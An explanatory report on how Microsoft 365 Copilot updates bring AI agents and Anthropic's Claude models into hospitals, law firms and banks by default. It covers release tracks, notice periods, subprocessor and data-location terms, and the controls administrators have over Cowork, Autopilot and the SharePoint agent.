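# AI agents arriving through default software updates in regulated workplaces

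## How software updates bring AI agents into regulated work

Hospitals, law firms and financial firms do much of their daily work in rented mail, document, calendar, messaging and record systems that run on a supplier's servers and change from week to week. Suppliers now use these updates to deliver AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, with access to tools or data such as mail, files and calendars. An organisation can therefore acquire an agent that nobody there decided to buy, inside a program its staff have used for years. Some agents are default-off, meaning inactive until an administrator turns them on, while others are default-on, meaning active until an administrator turns them off.

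All three sectors hold information that the law already protects. Hospitals must keep patients' health information confidential, in the United States under the privacy law HIPAA. Law firms must keep clients' secrets. Brokers and banks must supervise their staff's dealings with customers and keep records of them.

### What makes software an agent

In a hypothetical heart clinic, a secretary uses a mail program with an AI drafting tool. When a patient writes to ask for a new appointment, the secretary clicks a button and the tool drafts a reply to the message on the screen. The secretary reads every word and corrects the draft before sending it. The tool does nothing between clicks.

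Then an update adds an agent to the same program. The secretary types that the doctor is away on Thursday and the clinic has to be rescheduled. The agent opens the calendar, searches the shared folders for the patient list, looks for free slots, writes to eighteen patients, reads their replies as they come in and changes the bookings. It does some of this after the secretary has gone home.

Microsoft sells both kinds of tool under the name Copilot. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) distinguishes asking a quick question in Chat from handing a whole workflow to Cowork, Copilot's agent for longer tasks. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026) describes an agent that makes a plan and carries it out across emails, meetings, messages and files, with the user's approval along the way. The hypothetical agent in the clinic works without that approval.

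The agent needs far more access than the drafting tool. Software can draft a reply from one message, but to reschedule a clinic it needs the mailbox, the calendar and the folders. If it works under the secretary's account, it can in principle open whatever that account can open, which is often more than anyone intended. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, permissions in customers' systems were "an unmanaged jungle" and files were protected by being hard to find. A search might find a personnel file left in an open folder six years ago that the secretary would never come across.

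Agents also make records harder to interpret. If the log shows eighteen messages from the secretary's account, the hospital may be unable to tell which ones a person wrote. If one patient receives another patient's details, it is unclear whether the secretary who gave the instruction, the IT department that left the agent on, or the supplier is responsible. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) list unclear accountability and permissions that outlast their task among the problems health systems face as agents spread. They add that HIPAA has no rules specific to agents, although its access and audit requirements still apply, and that no standard exists for logging what an agent did. Their numerical results come from simulated hospitals with assumed probabilities, so the paper is more useful for identifying questions to ask than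 for estimating how often things go wrong.

### How a change reaches the customer

Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Outlook, Word and Teams, has the best-documented update process. Each customer has a tenant, its own separate account and settings within the shared service. Administrators, usually in the IT department, control those settings, including any that come with a new feature, but not which version of the service the tenant runs. Microsoft explains in its change guide that running particular versions of a global cloud service for particular tenants would be impractical. Customers can choose a slower update channel for the desktop programs.

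Microsoft releases a new feature first to the team that built it, then to a wider group of colleagues, then to the whole company, then to customers who have asked for early releases, and finally to everyone else. According to its release notes, Microsoft (2026) also gives Copilot features to some of a customer's users before the rest, so two secretaries at neighbouring desks can have different software for a while. Microsoft tells administrators that it cannot give the exact date a change will reach their organisation, though for some features it posts a status of "Scheduled", "Rolling out" or "Launched".

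Administrators learn of these changes from the Message center, a page of numbered notices. Microsoft has long committed to giving at least 30 days' notice of major updates that require action, which can include new services that are on by default and changes to where data is stored. In April 2026 it began to revise that system, starting with Copilot. Barber, a manager on the Microsoft team responsible, said AI features were arriving faster than traditional change management could handle. Microsoft (2026) describes a new model in which customers choose between three tracks. Frontier gives previews to volunteers. Standard, the default, delivers features as soon as they are generally available. Deferred delays eligible major features for 30 days to allow time for security or compliance review.

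Microsoft also changed its notices. In *What's new in Message center*, it promises "launch-day announcements instead of early notifications". Taken at face value, this moves the time for review from before the release to after it, and only customers who pick the Deferred track get any time at all. Microsoft still announces some changes weeks ahead, so it doesn't follow this wording strictly. The notices have improved in that they now include a section on compliance effects and state whether a feature is opt-in or on by default.

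The Deferred track can leave less than 30 days for testing. Microsoft explains in its answers to administrators that the 30 days start when the worldwide rollout to Standard customers begins. If a feature takes three weeks to reach a hospital's testers, they have about nine days before their colleagues get it. Administrators cannot choose which features to defer, and a change that Microsoft makes to a whole tenant may reach everyone at once, whatever their track.

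Office Watch, a site critical of Microsoft, complained that the new release model came without warning because its rollout began on 16 April, the day it was announced. That is true of the settings, but Microsoft's notice scheduled the first use of the tracks for Copilot features for late May, which left administrators about six weeks to choose one. Google has a similar arrangement for its office suite, with a shorter delay. In 2023, Google's *Choose when users get new features* described a gap of at least one week between a feature's release on the fast track and its release on the default track.

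### Announced, visible, available, on, permanent

Discussions of these updates tend to run together five situations that mean very different things to a compliance officer.

A supplier's plans for a feature can change after it announces them. In October 2026 Microsoft notified some customers that Security Copilot, its AI tool for security teams, would appear in their tenants automatically. Topedia Blog's *Security Copilot is not auto-provisioned for some Microsoft 365 E5/E7 customers* (2026) reported that Microsoft had published the notice by mistake and reverted it. In September 2025 Microsoft told administrators that it would begin installing the Copilot app automatically that October (Microsoft, 2025). By June 2026 it had rewritten the notice to say that installation would "resume" that month.

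Employees may see an AI agent in their software before they can use it. Microsoft gives administrators one setting for whether employees see agents such as Cowork and a separate page for access and spending. buckleyPLANET's *Before Anyone Uses Cowork, Set Up Copilot Usage-Based Billing* (2026) describes the resulting confusion, in which employees click on Cowork, get a "request access" message and call the help desk.

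That message marks a feature that employees can request and an administrator can approve or refuse. Some agents arrive switched off. Suppliers call a product "generally available" when it is finished and on sale. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork generally available today* (2026) announced Cowork's worldwide release in June, but no employee could use it until an administrator had set up billing.

When a feature is on by default, an administrator who does nothing accepts it. According to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), Claude models from the AI company Anthropic will become active in Copilot on 9 December 2026 for UK, EU and EFTA tenants that have made no choice. Most new Microsoft 365 features are on by default. Microsoft acknowledged in an earlier version of its change guide that customers could not make "off" the general default, and added that very few used the switches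 they did have. The default therefore determines whether most organisations get a feature, presumably including many that never discussed it.

Finally, administrators cannot remove a feature if the supplier provides no switch for it. Microsoft does not promise a switch for every feature. It refers administrators to existing controls "when available" and invites them to ask their account team for more. Administrators can, however, refuse both Cowork and the Claude models.

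### Why purchasing rules miss an update

When a hospital buys software in the traditional way, its security and legal staff examine a particular product, then negotiate and sign a contract before anyone installs it. An update later changes the product they approved, and nothing in the purchasing process sends it back to them for review.

Researchers have described this gap in government purchasing. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes a purchase that began as ordinary software and later gained an AI component that could affect decisions on claims. Nobody had considered that component at the start, and the purchasing process had no step for going back to assess it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports that three of the cities in its interviews had set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff outside the formal purchasing process. Such a review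 can catch free or low-cost tools that a purchasing department would never look at. Although this evidence comes from government, the same mechanism applies in hospitals and banks, because a feature added at no extra charge under an existing licence is not a new purchase and does not trigger a purchasing review.

Agents that cost extra still require a decision to buy. Cowork, for example, needs a spending policy that someone has to approve. But the approver is deciding about money and may never ask about patient data. The organisation may also make this decision only once. According to buckleyPLANET, Microsoft's default spending policy covers all users unless the administrator narrows it, and an option named "Auto-apply new services" is on from the start. A hospital that approves the policy to try Cowork may find that it has also approved later paid agents.

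### Supplied agents and shadow AI

Agents that arrive this way differ from shadow AI, the AI tools that employees use for work without the organisation's approval, though people often confuse the two because both can escape compliance review. Suppose a nurse uses a private email address to sign up for a free transcription service and lets it listen to a ward meeting. The hospital has no contract with the service, no log of what it recorded and no way to turn it off, and may not know it exists. When an agent comes from the hospital's own office software supplier, the hospital already has a signed contract, and an administrator can usually see and restrict the agent.

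Approving a supplier does not mean approving everything it later adds. An update can bring in a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on the supplier's behalf. Anthropic is a subprocessor for Microsoft when Copilot uses Claude, which is why ChangePilot tells administrators to treat the Claude setting as a decision about data processing as well as AI. The hospital vetted Microsoft but may not have reviewed Anthropic.

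### The claim that updates outrun review

Critics of these defaults claim that new AI features reach staff before the people responsible for confidentiality, records or supervision have examined them. Microsoft partly agrees about the speed of updates. Barber's case for the new release tracks rests on that speed, and the change guide warns that an IT department that holds every change for review could be 60 changes behind after a month.

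That figure is weaker than it looks because it is an illustration. The older version of the guide calculates it by assuming 720 changes a year, spread evenly, and a department that clears none of them in its first month. The guide argues against blocking updates wholesale. Microsoft advises regulated customers to examine the high-impact changes and let the rest through, which is reasonable if they can tell the two apart. The Copilot release notes for one week in early November 2026 include an agent that builds lists in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. A compliance officer might need to see that change, but not the link that jumps to edited cells in Excel, which appears in the same notes.

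A review can also fail because the notice may not reach compliance staff. Microsoft's "Compliance administrator" role does not by itself give access to the Message center, so someone must also assign a role such as "Message center reader". In a hospital that has not done this, extending the notice period from 30 days to 300 would make little difference, because the notice goes to the IT department. The scale of the problem is limited, however, because agents such as Cowork require a paid Copilot licence. Microsoft puts the number of these licences at over 30 million, about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's installed base.

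Defenders of default-on agents argue that they are safer than what staff would otherwise use. They say employees want these tools, and if the employer offers none, some will paste patient letters into a private chatbot account. An agent inside the office suite at least comes with a contract, a log and an off switch. This argument is plausible, but it holds only where the agent replaces an unapproved tool. A default-on feature also reaches employees who would have used no AI at all, and for them it only adds exposure. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence that staff gave up unapproved tools when the supplied one arrived, which licence counts cannot provide.

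## Claude models switched on in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft built Copilot on AI models from OpenAI. In September 2025 it began adding Claude models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. It has since changed the default setting for Claude in stages, and the next change is due on 9 December 2026. For organisations that made no choice, the default determined whether a second AI company could process the text of their documents and messages.

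Claude is a model, not an agent, but several of Copilot's agents use it, including Cowork and Researcher, which handles long research tasks. An administrator who accepts or refuses Claude is therefore also deciding which agents staff can use.

The default depends on the customer's location. Microsoft groups the EU with the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) because its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process certain customers' data within the region, covers both. For a commercial tenant whose administrator made no choice, the default has been as follows.

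| From | Most countries | EU and EFTA | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | Off | Off | Off |
| 7 January 2026 | On | Off | Off |
| 4 May 2026 | On | On in Excel and PowerPoint for some tenants, otherwise off | On in Excel and PowerPoint for some tenants, otherwise off |
| 9 December 2026 (scheduled) | On | On, with processing inside the EU Data Boundary | On, with processing reportedly in the US |

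### An opt-in outside Microsoft's contract

On 24 September 2025 Microsoft added Claude to Researcher and to Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom agents. Microsoft (2025) told administrators that the models were off by default and that separate terms governed their use.

According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025), a customer that turned Claude on under those terms was sharing its data with Anthropic, outside Microsoft's systems and audit controls. The data protection addendum (DPA), the part of the contract that governs how Microsoft and its subprocessors handle customer data, did not apply, and neither did Microsoft's commitments on data location, auditing, service levels and copyright. Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing addendum applied instead. Tony Redmond, who writes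 for the site, thought the loss of compliance functions such as audit records would put off all but a few tenants.

These terms were poor for a hospital or a bank, but the decision was easy because nothing changed until an administrator acted. Microsoft's warning was also blunt enough that anyone who read it would know to ask a lawyer first.

### Thirty days' notice

On 8 December 2025 Microsoft announced that it would make Anthropic a subprocessor and, from 7 January 2026, turn Claude on by default for most commercial customers. According to Microsoft's documentation, its own product terms, DPA and copyright commitment would now cover Claude.

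The new contract removed the main objection to Claude, but because Microsoft also turned the models on by default, a customer's staff could start using them without anyone there having to read it. Microsoft could have improved the terms and left the models off by default, as it did in Europe.

The period from 8 December to 7 January exactly met Microsoft's 30-day commitment for major updates, but it included only about 20 working days in the United States because of Christmas and New Year. In its notice, *Coming Soon* (MC1193290), Microsoft told administrators that they could opt out immediately. The new switch was supposed to appear on the day of the announcement, but Redmond was still waiting for it in his own tenant when he wrote Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*.

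In practice, some customers had longer. Microsoft had expected Claude to reach Researcher in all affected tenants by the end of January, but in February it reported that validation was taking more time. On 3 March it updated the same notice to say it expected to finish the rollout at the end of that month. A hospital that missed the January date might still have found the setting before anyone there used Claude in Researcher.

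Compliance staff could also learn of the change without access to the Message center. McCann (2025) covered it for the trade press the next day in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, calling it a significant shift from the opt-in arrangement. Customers can subscribe to changes in Microsoft's published list of subprocessors, although their contractual right to object to a new subprocessor is separate from this switch. Nobody could complete the review from the notice alone. A US hospital, for example, had to establish whether its HIPAA contract with Microsoft covered Claude.

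Microsoft left the new switch off for tenants in the EU, EFTA and the UK because Claude fell outside the EU Data Boundary and Microsoft's commitments to process data within particular countries. European and UK customers who had already opted in under Anthropic's terms had to opt in again under the new terms. Government customers had no switch because Claude in Copilot lacked certification under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

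On 9 July 2026 Microsoft announced a similar change for OpenAI with 15 days' notice, half the 30 days customers had for Claude. Copilot had until then used OpenAI models that Microsoft operated itself, and the new setting let it send data to models that OpenAI operates. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the setting was off at first and would turn on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator had selected "No users". Microsoft revised the text of the notice on the fifth day.

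### A separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint

A European or UK organisation that did not change the Claude switch in January could reasonably believe it was not using Claude, but after 4 May 2026 it could no longer be certain.

In the spring Microsoft introduced an additional setting for those regions, named "Copilot in M365 apps with Anthropic models". This apps setting governs Claude only in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, whereas the January switch, or global setting, governs it throughout Copilot. Microsoft told administrators in *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* that the apps setting was on for their tenant and that Claude would become available in Excel and PowerPoint on 4 May if they did nothing. Word would follow in the summer. The apps setting made a difference only to organisations whose global setting was off, including any that had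 turned it off on purpose.

Microsoft said in the notice that Anthropic would process this data outside the EU Data Boundary. It added that it would store no customer data outside the boundary and would encrypt everything in transit. Those assurances help an organisation whose rules concern where records are kept, but not one that has promised its clients to process their documents only in Europe.

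Tophhie Cloud Blog's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026) reproduced the notice on 4 April, so customers again had at least 30 days. Microsoft's documentation lists the default as on for European and UK tenants created after 25 March 2026 and directs administrators of older tenants to the Message center. In a blog post, Everywan objects that a company's sign-up date determined where Microsoft's software processed its content, and that Microsoft published no default for older tenants, which must be the large majority. The notice was addressed to "your tenant", which suggests that Microsoft sent it to the customers concerned. It also made the default subject to Anthropic's available capacity. Some existing tenants therefore had Claude on in these apps, but the public documents don't show what share.

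Several advisers nevertheless kept reporting that the whole region was exempt. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes Claude as disabled by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and UK. Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*, repeated this in an update dated 12 June, more than a month after the apps setting took effect. In September, Cyberdine Systems' *Copilot*, published by a Swiss hosting company, told Swiss readers that the models were off in their tenants unless somebody had turned them on. All three are right about the global setting but wrong about a tenant created in April 2026, which would have had Claude in Excel by default.

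On 30 April, four days before the apps setting took effect, Microsoft (2026) announced that Claude for editing Word documents would be off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK until an administrator enabled it. This seems to conflict with the earlier notice that Word would join a setting that was already on. The Word notice most likely describes the global setting, because its instructions direct administrators to the switch that enables or disables Anthropic for the tenant. An administrator who had read only the Word notice would still have been misled about Excel.

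### The change scheduled for 9 December 2026

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft announced that it would bring Claude inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year. The announcement, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026), said the setting was disabled by default for EU and EFTA customers, who could enable it at any time. Within days, Microsoft announced in separate notices for the UK (MC1546435) and for the EU and EFTA (MC1546438) that it would enable the setting itself.

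For EU and EFTA tenants, Claude processing starts to move inside the EU Data Boundary in December, and on 9 December Microsoft enables Claude for tenants still on the default configuration, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). Processing for customers who already use Claude moves automatically. According to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), the move into the boundary removes an important compliance concern for many European organisations, but administrators should still pay close attention to the new default.

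For UK tenants, only the default changes. The UK is not in the EU Data Boundary, and ChangePilot notes that Microsoft has announced no commitment to process Claude data in the UK. Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, cites The Register in reporting that Anthropic processes it in the United States. Topedia Blog's *Reminder* says that Microsoft began offering processing within the UK by the end of 2025 but excluded Claude from that commitment. In December 2025, Redmond guessed that Microsoft had left Claude off by default in Europe and the UK because Anthropic processed data in the US. If he was right, that reason no longer applies to EU customers but still applies to UK ones.

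Microsoft is treating earlier choices the same way in both regions. It will keep a setting of "All users", "No users" or "Specific users and groups", and will move tenants with no selection to "All users". It is also retiring the option to allow Claude only in the Microsoft 365 apps and will move tenants on that option to "All users" unless they choose something else first.

For eleven months, a European administrator could keep the global setting off by doing nothing, although the apps setting might be on. From 9 December, the global setting stays off only if an administrator has selected "No users". A compliance officer who checked in the autumn and correctly recorded the global setting as off, without selecting "No users", would still have Claude enabled by Christmas.

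The retired option also links two defaults. Suppose a law firm in Dublin opened its tenant in April 2026 and never looked at the Claude settings. By May its lawyers had Claude in Excel and PowerPoint because the apps setting was on. On 9 December they are due to get it throughout Copilot and in Copilot Studio, without anyone at the firm having made a decision. The outcome is less clear if an administrator turned the global setting off in January and never touched the apps setting, since that tenant could count either as having chosen "No users" or as allowing Claude in the apps. The safe course is to open the page and select "No users" again before 9 December.

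Administrators had about a month to act before the changes took effect on 9 December. The Register reported the UK change on 10 November, and Topedia Blog described the EU change on 14 November. Microsoft's own notices may have appeared a few days earlier. Administrators can still turn Claude off after 9 December, but this doesn't affect material Copilot has already sent to Anthropic.

### What an administrator can choose, and what refusing costs

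The setting is in the Microsoft 365 admin center under Copilot > Settings > View all, on the "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors" page. An administrator selects Anthropic and chooses all users, no users, or specific users and groups. If Claude is on, settings in a separate admin center control whether people can use it to build agents in Copilot Studio.

Only an AI administrator or global administrator can do this. Cyberdine Systems points out that no one else can see the page, and suspects this is why many businesses never raised the question. In a hospital, the person responsible for patient confidentiality will usually have to ask the IT department what the setting is.

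When Microsoft turned Claude on by default in January, administrators could only accept or refuse it for their whole tenant. Microsoft later announced that from late April they could assign a model provider to particular users or groups. Until then, a US hospital could not give Claude to its finance department without also giving it to the wards, and if it wanted time to decide, it had to refuse Claude for everyone.

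Refusing is quick, as Topedia Blog reported in January that an explicit choice took one click. Microsoft also lets customers turn Claude on again later, so an organisation that could not finish its review in 30 days could refuse first and review afterwards. This weakens the claim that the update came too fast for review. The claim is stronger for organisations where nobody with the right role read the notice, or where nobody told the person with that role what to do.

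Refusing Claude also means losing features, and this loss grew during 2026. In January, Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, wrote that the only functionality customers would lose by disabling Claude was the Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents, which create whole documents, spreadsheets and presentations and for which Microsoft had no equivalent. A notice from Microsoft (2026) confirms that customers had to connect to Claude to use these agents, which could draw on the web and on files the user pointed to but not on the organisation's other work data.

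By June, more features required Claude. Berry, who works for the same firm, found that Cowork and the AI functions in SharePoint used Claude and offered no other model, so neither would work in a tenant that had turned Anthropic off. A bank that wanted Cowork in June therefore had to accept Anthropic as a subprocessor, whatever it had decided about Cowork's own controls. Copilot's ordinary functions still ran on OpenAI's models.

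That makes the setting awkward to decide. It concerns who handles data, which is a matter for privacy or legal staff, but switching it off removes tools that other departments may already be using. An organisation that accepts the default in January and reaches a firm view on data location in July would have to take Cowork away from people to act on it. Claude also comes with the Copilot licence at no extra charge, so it triggers no purchasing review.

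Staff cannot always tell which company's model they are using. Microsoft promised labels in Copilot to show when Claude is in use, and users of Researcher and Excel originally chose it by clicking "Try Claude". Berry found that some features still did not make clear which model was in use. In those features, a firm that allows Claude for some work and forbids it for other work cannot rely on employees to follow the rule, so it has to enforce it by choosing who has access.

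### Models that stay off

Microsoft has not extended the default to Anthropic's most advanced models. It classes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "Anthropic models with Data Retention" because Anthropic insists on keeping the data it receives. These models have a separate setting, which is off in every region and is not affected by the 9 December change.

The contract for these models resembles the one Microsoft offered in September 2025. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted by Topedia Blog, Anthropic stores the data, and the customer's agreement with Microsoft, including the DPA, does not cover it. Cyberdine Systems, drawing on the same documentation, reports that Anthropic keeps user inputs and model outputs for up to 30 days. If its misuse checks flag content, Anthropic may keep that content for up to two years and the resulting scores for up to seven. It does not train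 models on the data without express permission.

Law firms and hospitals have to account for every copy of a confidential record, so it matters a great deal whether a model keeps nothing or may keep flagged text for two years. An automated misuse check might well flag what a lawyer writes for a fraud case or what a doctor writes about an overdose.

Microsoft seems to have shared the concern. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention terms. The article relayed a Reuters report that cited The Verge, so the account is third-hand, but the caution fits the setting Microsoft gave its customers. Microsoft kept the models off until someone at the customer asked for them, even though they were the most capable it offered.

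### Model choice and where the data goes

Microsoft argues for adding Claude on the grounds that the best model for a task keeps changing, and that customers should be able to switch models without taking on a new supplier each time. Lamanna, the executive in charge of Copilot, describes a single product in which models from several companies come with the same security, compliance and administrative controls. Administrators decide who may use Claude, and customer data is not used to train foundation models. Once Claude is inside the EU Data Boundary, European customers can use it without giving up the commitments on where their data is processed.

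This argument has considerable merit for a regulated organisation, since a law firm that wanted Claude without Microsoft would have to negotiate and monitor a contract with Anthropic itself. It is weaker for the models that retain data, which do not come with the same commitments. It also supports offering Claude, but not turning it on for customers who have expressed no choice. Lamanna made the case equally well in a post of 5 November, when the default was off and the decision was left to each European administrator.

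Redmond thought Microsoft had rushed Claude out in September 2025 and explained it badly. In December he wrote that the company could have avoided much of the fuss by saying from the start that it was working to give customers the same protection whichever model they used. But he welcomed the choice of models, and the new contract had resolved most of the objections he had raised less than three months before. He said he would turn Claude on in his own tenant, which was in one of the regions where it was off, because he liked its results in Researcher. That is a fair reason for a technology writer, but a hospital would need to consider more than the quality of the results.

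The objection that remained after the new contract was about where data is processed. Berry explains that Microsoft runs its usual OpenAI models in Azure, its own cloud, whereas using Claude meant sending data to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centers, mostly in the United States. As a subprocessor, Anthropic is bound by Microsoft's terms, but this does not change where its servers are. Berry doubted that this would satisfy every company that is subject to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, or has strict rules of its own. Jersey Finance gives the example of a UK legal team that uses Researcher with Claude to analyse contracts. If the firm has agreed with a client to keep the work in the UK, a better DPA with Microsoft does not make this use of Claude acceptable.

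Redmond and Berry both object that data may go somewhere the customer has not considered, though neither points to a breach or a misused record. The December move should resolve most of this concern for EU and EFTA tenants, but it remains for UK tenants and the many customers elsewhere who have rules about data location. Berry advises any customer with unanswered questions to disable Anthropic immediately and keep it off until they are answered. According to Berry's June account of the product, a hospital that follows this advice cannot use Cowork in the meantime.

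## Copilot Cowork and Autopilot, and the controls administrators have

The benefits and risks of Cowork for a hospital depend on what the agent can do. Microsoft first sold Copilot as a tool for answering questions and drafting text. By the end of 2026, it had added agents that write reports, rearrange files, send messages and keep working overnight. Some of these agents are on by default, and others are off.

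| Agent | What it can read | What it can do | Approval by a person | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and Analyst | The web, the user's work files and messages, data the user supplies | Write reports, analyse data | None needed, since the user gets a result to read | On with a Copilot licence |
| Copilot in SharePoint | SharePoint content the user can open | Create, edit and reorganise documents, sites and libraries | Microsoft describes no separate step | On since mid-June 2026 |
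| Cowork | Mail, meetings, messages and files, plus websites if an administrator allows it | Send messages, change meetings, edit and move files | Needed before those actions | Off until an administrator enables billing |
| Autopilot | Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and connected business services | Pursue a goal for weeks without prompting | Needed at some steps, unless an administrator allows automatic approval | In preview, and needs billing |

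### From answering questions to doing work

Researcher searches the web and the user's work files and messages, then writes a report. Analyst analyzes data such as spreadsheets. Both return something to read, so an error does harm only if someone relies on it. The larger risk is in what they read, because Researcher may quote a file that the user's account was given access to by mistake.

Cowork also acts on what it reads. Microsoft gave it to Frontier customers on 30 March 2026 and released it generally on 16 June. Microsoft's March notice lists actions that need the user's explicit approval, including sending an email or Teams message, rescheduling a meeting, and editing or moving a file. Reading is not on the list. If the secretary in the heart clinic asks Cowork to reschedule Thursday's patients, the secretary can stop a message to the wrong patient, but by then Cowork has already opened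 the patient list and passed its contents to an AI model.

Plugins extend Cowork to other companies' products. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), nine partner plugins were available at launch, including Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, and plugins from the financial data companies Moody's and Morningstar. Cowork can also work in the Edge browser on the user's own computer, using the user's existing sign-ins. If a hospital's record system runs in a browser, the agent could reach patient records that nobody has connected to Copilot. Microsoft introduced browser use to Frontier customers with the feature turned off. Administrators can turn it off for the whole organisation or block particular sites, according to Microsoft's guide to managing Cowork.

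Because Cowork runs on Microsoft's servers, a task continues after the user closes the laptop, and users can schedule work to repeat every day or week. Microsoft introduced a more autonomous agent, Autopilot, on 25 September 2026 as part of a redesigned Copilot app, along with Home, which combines Chat and Cowork, and Code, which builds small applications from a description. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a user gives Autopilot a name, a role and a goal, and it keeps working while the user is away. Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft executive, said the autonomy that makes such agents good also makes them "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

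*Microsoft Rebuilds Copilot Around Home, Code, Autopilot* (Millward, 2026) describes an agent that watches channels, follows up on conversations and returns to projects without a prompt. In one of Microsoft's demonstrations, it collects receipts from an inbox, enters them in a web-based expense form and checks with the user before submitting. On 17 November, Spataro announced that Autopilot was starting to reach Frontier customers, so most hospitals and law firms do not have it yet.

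Each Autopilot has its own identity, separate from its user's account. This should help in a case like the clinic's eighteen messages, because the hospital could tell which ones the agent sent and which the secretary sent. The hospital would still have to work out who is responsible for the agent's messages. The secretary may have set the goal, but colleagues can also address the agent in Teams, and an administrator may have allowed it to act without asking. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) lists automatic approval among the settings that administrators control. A hospital that relies on staff to check what the agent does needs to review that setting before anyone starts using the agent.

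Human approval can also become a formality. Quickenden (2026), in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*, describes a demonstration at Microsoft's Ignite conference in which an Autopilot prepared 40 Teams replies and queued them for its user to edit. Quickenden thinks this frees people to concentrate on decisions. But checking the replies at half a minute each would take 20 minutes, and someone with 40 plausible drafts and a meeting in five minutes may well approve them all. The record would look the same as if they had read each one.

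### An "off" setting that stopped covering two agents

Until December 2025, a hospital that wanted no agents could select "No users" in Copilot's agent settings. Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), published on 12 November, told administrators that from 15 December this setting would no longer remove Researcher and Analyst. The two agents would disappear from the side menu, but anyone with a Copilot licence could still open them through the tools in Copilot Chat.

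Microsoft called the two agents part of the core Copilot experience and attributed the change to customer feedback. That is plausible, since a company that disabled agents to stop staff building their own might still have wanted a research tool it was paying for. Microsoft also said in the same notice that it had identified no compliance considerations, which is harder to accept. A privacy officer who had recorded agents as disabled could check the setting in January, find "No users" still selected, and wrongly conclude that nobody could use Researcher.

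Administrators could still block Researcher and Analyst individually in the agent inventory, a separate page, and Microsoft left existing blocks in force. The 33 days' notice was long enough to do this, but an organisation that had already refused agents had to notice that its refusal now covered less and then block the two agents in the inventory. Microsoft is treating the Claude setting better in this respect, because "No users" there keeps its earlier meaning.

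The two changes could combine. A US hospital that had disabled agents in the autumn of 2025 and changed no other settings would have kept Researcher in December, then received Claude in Researcher by default over the following months. It could therefore have had an agent it believed was off, using a model from a company it had never reviewed.

### Copilot in SharePoint becomes opt-out

Microsoft's agent for SharePoint began as a preview called Knowledge Agent, which administrators had to opt into. On 15 May 2026, Microsoft announced that the agent would appear automatically from mid-June for everyone with a Copilot licence. Users with editing rights can tell it in ordinary language to organise a library, build a site or update documents, according to Microsoft's *Copilot in SharePoint will start rolling out to all tenants* (2026).

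The agent can see and change only what its user can. This protects files the user cannot open, but it protects files the user can edit less. Suppose a trainee at a law firm can edit a library of closed cases. The trainee might misfile a few documents in an afternoon of working by hand, but a badly worded instruction to the agent could rearrange the whole library.

Administrators did not have to do anything to accept the agent, but during the preview they could opt out only through PowerShell, a tool for typing commands to Microsoft's systems, which took some technical skill. The setting's default was "NoSites", which made the agent unavailable everywhere, and Microsoft was going to change the default to "AllSites". Administrators who wanted to opt out would also choose "NoSites", so someone checking the setting in May could not tell from the value whether a colleague had chosen it or it was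 still the default.

Microsoft promised to honour existing opt-outs, so its systems presumably record whether someone chose the value. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* nevertheless advised administrators to enter "NoSites" again and to check it after the rollout began. This was sensible, since repeating one command takes little effort and a mistake could affect every site.

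Allowing the agent on some sites but not others was harder. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in SharePoint (preview)* limits an administrator's list of included or excluded sites to 100. A hospital with 400 sites could therefore block the agent on up to 100 of them, or allow it on up to 100 and no others. It could protect more sites with Restricted Content Discovery, but this also removes their content from organisation-wide search. Site owners could hide the Copilot button from visitors, but not from people who can edit the site. The guide describes the agent as on by default, but further down still lists "NoSites" as the default value.

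Turning off Anthropic's models would not have kept the agent out either. Berry found in June that SharePoint's AI functions depended on Claude, but Microsoft planned to run the opt-out version on an OpenAI model.

Microsoft began charging by use for some of the agent's advanced functions at its general release on 30 September. *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026) gives image generation and reports on site usage as examples. An administrator now has to agree to pay for those functions.

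### Cowork needs someone to enable billing

At its general release, Cowork stayed off until an administrator enabled usage-based billing, under which Microsoft charges for each task according to the computing it uses. Doing nothing therefore had the opposite effect to doing nothing in SharePoint. Microsoft warned in its release notice that preview users would lose Cowork on 1 July if their administrators did not act.

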